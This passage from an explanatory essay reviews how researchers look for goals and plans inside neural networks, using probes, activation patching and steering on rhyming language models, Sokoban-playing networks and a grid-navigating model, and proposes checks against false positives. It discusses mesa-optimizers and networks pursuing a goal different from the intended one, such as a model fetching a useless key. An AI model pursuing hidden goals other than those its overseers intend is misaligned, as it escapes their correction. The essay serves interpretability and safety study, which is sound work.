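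Detailed balance might even be evidence against planning, because it makes a sequence of steps as likely as its reverse. Someone making tea boils the water, pours it and drinks, in that order. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* treats detailed balance as the null hypothesis, the least sequence-like behaviour a hierarchical Markov model can describe. Whether detailed balance holds also depends on the scale of description. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) finds that text from GPT-2, an early language model, is strongly irreversible word by word, largely because a reversed sentence is ungrammatical.

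Agents that keep a growing record of their work are harder to test because they never return to an earlier state, so their states form no loops. To obtain loops, an investigator would have to ignore part of the record, but *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* cautions that a simplified description may lack detailed balance even when the full system has it.

No independent group seems to have repeated the measurements yet. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies similar physics to groups of models, lists direct tests of detailed balance as future work. It also reports that rewording a prompt can greatly change the fitted quantities, which is a reason to check Song and colleagues' suggestion that the potential may not depend on the prompt.

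### A random walk as a control

The random-string agents show that detailed balance can fail, but they do not show that it indicates a goal when it holds. Testing that requires a process that has no goal but should still satisfy detailed balance. The simulated transitions in the table nearly meet this requirement, but their potential comes from the agent.

A cleaner control would be a walker who picks a street at random at every junction, including the street just used. From a dead end that leads to a six-way junction, the walker reaches the junction with probability 1 and returns with probability 1/6. The fit should therefore place the junction ln 6, or about 1.8, below the dead end, and in general the potential should be minus the logarithm of the number of streets at each junction. The walk satisfies detailed balance around every loop. Running the same analysis on 20,000 steps among 645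 junctions could show how high a correlation a walker with no destination produces, and how large a majority of its steps lead to lower potential.

The goal reading also leads to a prediction that does not follow for the walker. Experimenters could start the model from words whose letters add up to 60, 80 or 95 and check whether the potential falls as the total approaches 100. They could then change the requested total to 90. If the potential measures distance from the goal, the words with the lowest potential should then be those that add up to 90, and ATTITUDE should no longer be among them.

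## Looking for goals and plans inside neural networks

Experiments such as changing the requested total use only a model's answers. An investigator with access to the network can also record its activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input, and look for a goal or a plan in them.

### What a probe can read

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that an investigator trains to extract one piece of information from a network's activations. To look for plans in a game-playing network, the investigator lets it play thousands of games, records its activations at every move, and labels each record with a later event in that game, such as the direction a box moved. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible label. For each label, it multiplies every activation by the corresponding weight and adds up the results, then picks the label with the highest total. Training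 adjusts the weights to make the probe pick the correct label as often as possible. The investigator then tests the probe on new games.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network has a plan. Suppose a machine throws balls at different horizontal speeds, and each ball stays in the air for two seconds. Each ball lands at a distance equal to its speed times two seconds, so a linear probe that reads the speed at launch predicts the landing place perfectly two seconds in advance, even though the ball has no plan to land there.

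A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. If its input includes a complete map of a maze, it may learn to solve the maze even if the network does not. Investigators can check for this by training a second probe on the network's raw input. If the second probe does equally well, the activations gave the first probe no advantage over the raw input.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

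Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations and seeing what happens to the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a chosen list of numbers to the activations.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used both probes and patching on language models that were completing rhyming couplets. They trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe could predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This probe was much more accurate than one at the first word of the new line. The rhyming word came on average about eight tokens after the line break (a token is a word or part of a word). On ordinary text,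 probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency, which suggests that the models hold this information specifically for rhyming.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in 63% of completions at the most effective layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of this effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. These models still relied on the last word of the first line, and replacing that word's activations did change the rhyme. The probe had therefore found information at the line break that two of the three models hardly used.

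In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar use of the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated parts of the model with a network of 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognizable concept. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

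*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a representation as a plan only if it affects both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. This excludes cases where a model represents a rhyme early but the representation doesn't affect the words in between. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Some models have a feature for "accountant" that causes them to write "an", and removing the feature changes their output. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but by this standard even large models seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* reports that simpler steering methods can change the rhyme in many models. This shows that the steered activations affect the rhyme, but finding out whether the earlier words prepared for it requires examining those words too.

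### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The clearest evidence of plans comes from much smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. Each of the network's three layers has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square, and the network updates all the layers three times before every move.

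Their probes used the 32 numbers for a single square to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The researchers scored them with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. For upward pushes, a probe on the second layer scored 0.91, while a probe given only the contents of the same square on the board scored 0. When both probes were also given the eight surrounding squares, they scored 0.93 and 0.40. The first probe's accuracy therefore did not come only from the contents of nearby squares. Across a whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

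Bush and colleagues then steered the network in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. As a control, they added random weights of a similar size. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the network solved the level by the long route.

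| Layer | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control was necessary because random interference sometimes diverted the network from the short route. Interference based on the probes' weights worked much better, so the network does use the information that the probes read.

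A thrown ball would pass an equivalent test. If an experimenter replaces its launch speed of 3 metres per second with another ball's speed of 4, the ball lands at 8 metres instead of 6, just as the other ball would have. An experimenter can therefore use the launch speed both to predict and to control where the ball lands. Unlike a planner, the ball does not find another way to the same place if someone puts a wall in front of it.

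Bush and colleagues tried this with the Sokoban network by adding a wall across a planned route after the first step. In all five of their published examples, the plan changed to a route around the wall. When they instead removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of five examples. They designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that the network can change its plan but not how often it does.

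Finding a way around an obstacle is not enough to show planning, because water does it too. A stream flows around a stone, and water behind a dam rises until it spills over the lowest point. But water changes course only after it reaches the obstacle, whereas a planner can change course beforehand.

Another set of levels tests this. One box and target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target looks like progress but blocks the corridor. The network often made this mistake when it had to move at once, and did better when the researchers made it wait. With a corridor of 2 squares, it solved at least half of the 80 levels without waiting. To solve at least half with longer corridors, it had to wait two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. The board does not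 change during the wait, so a fixed rule that reacts only to the current board would choose the same move after it. The longer waits for longer corridors suggest that the network was extending a route back from the far end.

### How the Sokoban network forms its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's layers contain 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and identified 59 "path channels" that represent future movements. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not explain most of this difference, because doing the same to a random 37 of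 them still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels directly to make the player take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for channels that represent box movements, up from 82.5% with probes, and 53.2% of the time for channels that represent the player's movements, up from 20.7%. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

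The network builds routes from small pieces, using learned filters that extend each route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes conflict over a square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner. The network does not compare lengths, although its training penalized every step.

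This process resembles water spreading through a maze and reaching the exit by the shortest path first. But the network does the spreading in an internal copy of the board before any box moves, and its moves then depend on the result. Similarly, although water doesn't plan, a person who pours it through a model of a maze to find the way out is planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal planning. The evidence for planning is strong, and they found similar mechanisms in four networks from other training runs. It is less clear that the network has the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of search requires. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, which scores actions by the reward they should lead to. But the same activations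 also encode the route, so an experimenter cannot, as in simulated annealing, change a route's score without changing the route itself.

### A language model that navigates a grid

The Sokoban network was small enough for researchers to inspect every channel by hand. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger network, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open space to mazes.

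The model performed worse on larger and denser grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the only way to the goal was through a locked door, it always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key, though some of those would have been by chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's goal is exactly what its prompt requests. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games.

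They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A linear probe identified 39% of the squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, and a small neural network identified 76%. Even on the largest grids, the reconstructed positions of the player and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones.

An agent with a mistaken map can make a wrong move while pursuing its goal, so Arghal and colleagues checked the model's moves against the reconstructed maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They attribute many of the mistakes to inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% figure needs a control, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on any map. Comparing the moves with maps from unrelated runs would show how much agreement to expect by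 chance. Overall, 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grids and 82.5% on the reconstructed maps, so the real grids predicted its moves better.

Another probe predicted up to ten future moves at once. Using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Using activations from after the reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time, but did worse than before on sequences of five or more moves. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the activations encode less about the whole route and more about the next move.

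Random guesses would get all five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but they are easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. If 70% of moves repeated the previous one, for example, picking one direction at random and guessing it for all five moves would be right 6% of the time. A better comparison would be a simple rule that predicts each move from the one before it.

The intervention results were mostly negative. The researchers moved the player or the goal on the map and copied activations from the altered run into the original one. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once always changed it, but replacing all the activations for the map is close to giving the model a different map. In a control where the best move was the same on both maps, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts. The probes found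 information about the goal's position, but the experiments did not show which part of the network uses it.

### Measures that allow for ability

A system may perform poorly because it lacks ability, not because it lacks goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues compare a system's performance with the best its abilities allow, which can separate the two. Suppose a task has two independent parts, which a model can do 90% and 80% of the time when it attempts them separately. It should then be able to complete the whole task 72% of the time. If it succeeds only 54% of the time, it achieves three-quarters of what its abilities allow. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues found that language models' goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from their performance and generalizes across tasks.

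The comparison does not exclude a fixed reaction that happens to be optimal. An ordinary thermostat, for example, keeps a room as close to the set temperature as it can. The investigator also chooses the goal before measuring anything.

### An early attempt at a general detector

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in general rather than any particular goal. They trained some networks with sparse rewards, which arrive occasionally, and others with dense rewards, which arrive often. They treated sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart by their activations. Rajcic and Søgaard describe this method in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

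Such a classifier could succeed by recognizing traces of the training method, whether or not the networks have goals. Rajcic and Søgaard object that without an exact criterion for having a goal, nobody can properly check whether the classifier generalizes. They also object that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so a pattern that indicates a goal in one network may not indicate that goal in another.

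To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple classification tasks, then used another classifier to try to identify each network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights can be hard to read, but not that the networks contain no information about their tasks. If the two tasks require different boundaries between categories, an investigator could identify a network's task by giving it a few test inputs. The experiment also used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations. The result is a good reason to doubt detectors that have worked on only one family of networks, but weaker evidence against probing a particular network for a specific plan.

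### Checks from the physical cases

The physical systems suggest five checks on any claim to have found a goal or plan in a network.

| Check | False positive it could exclude | Carried out so far | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the represented goal | A quantity that merely falls, such as the height of a ball in a valley | Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues altered plans; Arghal and colleagues altered a goal's position | Move a represented target in Sokoban |
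| Change what actions do | A fixed reaction, such as a thermostat's | Yamin and colleagues swapped controls in small networks | Swap controls for a language model in its prompt |
| Block the usual route | A state that merely persists or a fixed course, such as a ball's flight | Bush and colleagues, in selected examples | Measure success rates on random levels |
| Compare with a simpler reactive model | A fixed reaction, or a goal supplied by the observer | Simple baselines for probes | Train a reactive copy of the network |
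| Test systems known to lack goals | A goal supplied by the observer | Random probe weights and ordinary text | Run the whole procedure on a simulated ball |

The first check applies a version of Flint's retargetability to a representation inside the network. The Sokoban experiments changed the route to a target, but not which squares counted as targets. A stronger test would erase the activations that mark a real target and create the same pattern on an empty square. If the network then pushed a box to the empty square, it would be reasonable to treat the represented target as its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly represent target locations, so experimenters could start with those. They would have to repeat the change at every step, because the network keeps receiving the real board as input.

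Changing what actions do is easier with a language model than with the Sokoban network. Experimenters could tell GPT-OSS-20B that "up" now moves the player down, and change the grid's rules to match. If the model then switched its moves, it would not be relying on a fixed association between a goal above it and the word "up". The Sokoban network would probably fail if someone swapped its controls without retraining it, but failing would not show that it had no plan. Unlike Yamin and colleagues' networks, it never trained with swapped controls, so it might plan a good route and then carry it out with the wrong moves.

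For the third check, experimenters could add walls to thousands of random levels, with half of the walls on planned routes and half elsewhere. A planner should change its route much more often when a wall blocks it. If the route changed equally often in both cases, the network might just be reacting to the appearance of a wall.

The existing baselines test the probes, but comparing the network with a reactive model would test its behaviour. Experimenters could train a small model to copy the Sokoban network's moves while seeing only the squares near the player. If the copy predicted those moves equally well in new levels, including the corridor levels, attributing a plan to the network would add nothing to the explanation, just as attributing desires to a lectern adds nothing. This result is unlikely for the Sokoban network, given the effect of waiting. It is more likely for a language model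 on an open grid, where moving towards the goal is nearly always optimal.

The last check tests the detector itself. Experimenters could train a network to predict where a thrown ball will land, then look for a "plan" to land there. A probe would find the landing place in the network's activations, and patching those activations would change the predicted landing. A detector that relied on these two results alone would report a plan in a network that only makes predictions. Also requiring evidence that the network chooses among actions and responds to their effects should prevent this error.

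### If a network passed every check

A network could pass all five checks and still have a different goal from the one the investigator had in mind. If every target in the training levels is red, like the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze, steering experiments in similar levels cannot show whether the network is seeking the target or anything red. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its internal state represents the colour, and this counts as a search for cheese only because of the mouse's surroundings. Experimenters can test such features separately only if they think of them.

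Nor would the checks establish that the network has a stake in reaching its goal, any more than a torpedo has.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues reported 456 unsuccessful patches, but patching all the layers together did change the model's moves, so the model may have used information about the goal's position that was spread across layers. Similarly, when Lindsey and colleagues found no planned-word features for a poem, they could not tell whether the model had written it without a plan or their method had missed the plan.

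The most serious limit is that probing requires a candidate goal, so it can't be used to look for goals that nobody suspects. Bush and colleagues knew that Sokoban is about boxes and targets, and used that knowledge to choose what their probes should predict. An investigator with no candidate goal, as in the case of the content recommender, has no labels to train a probe with.
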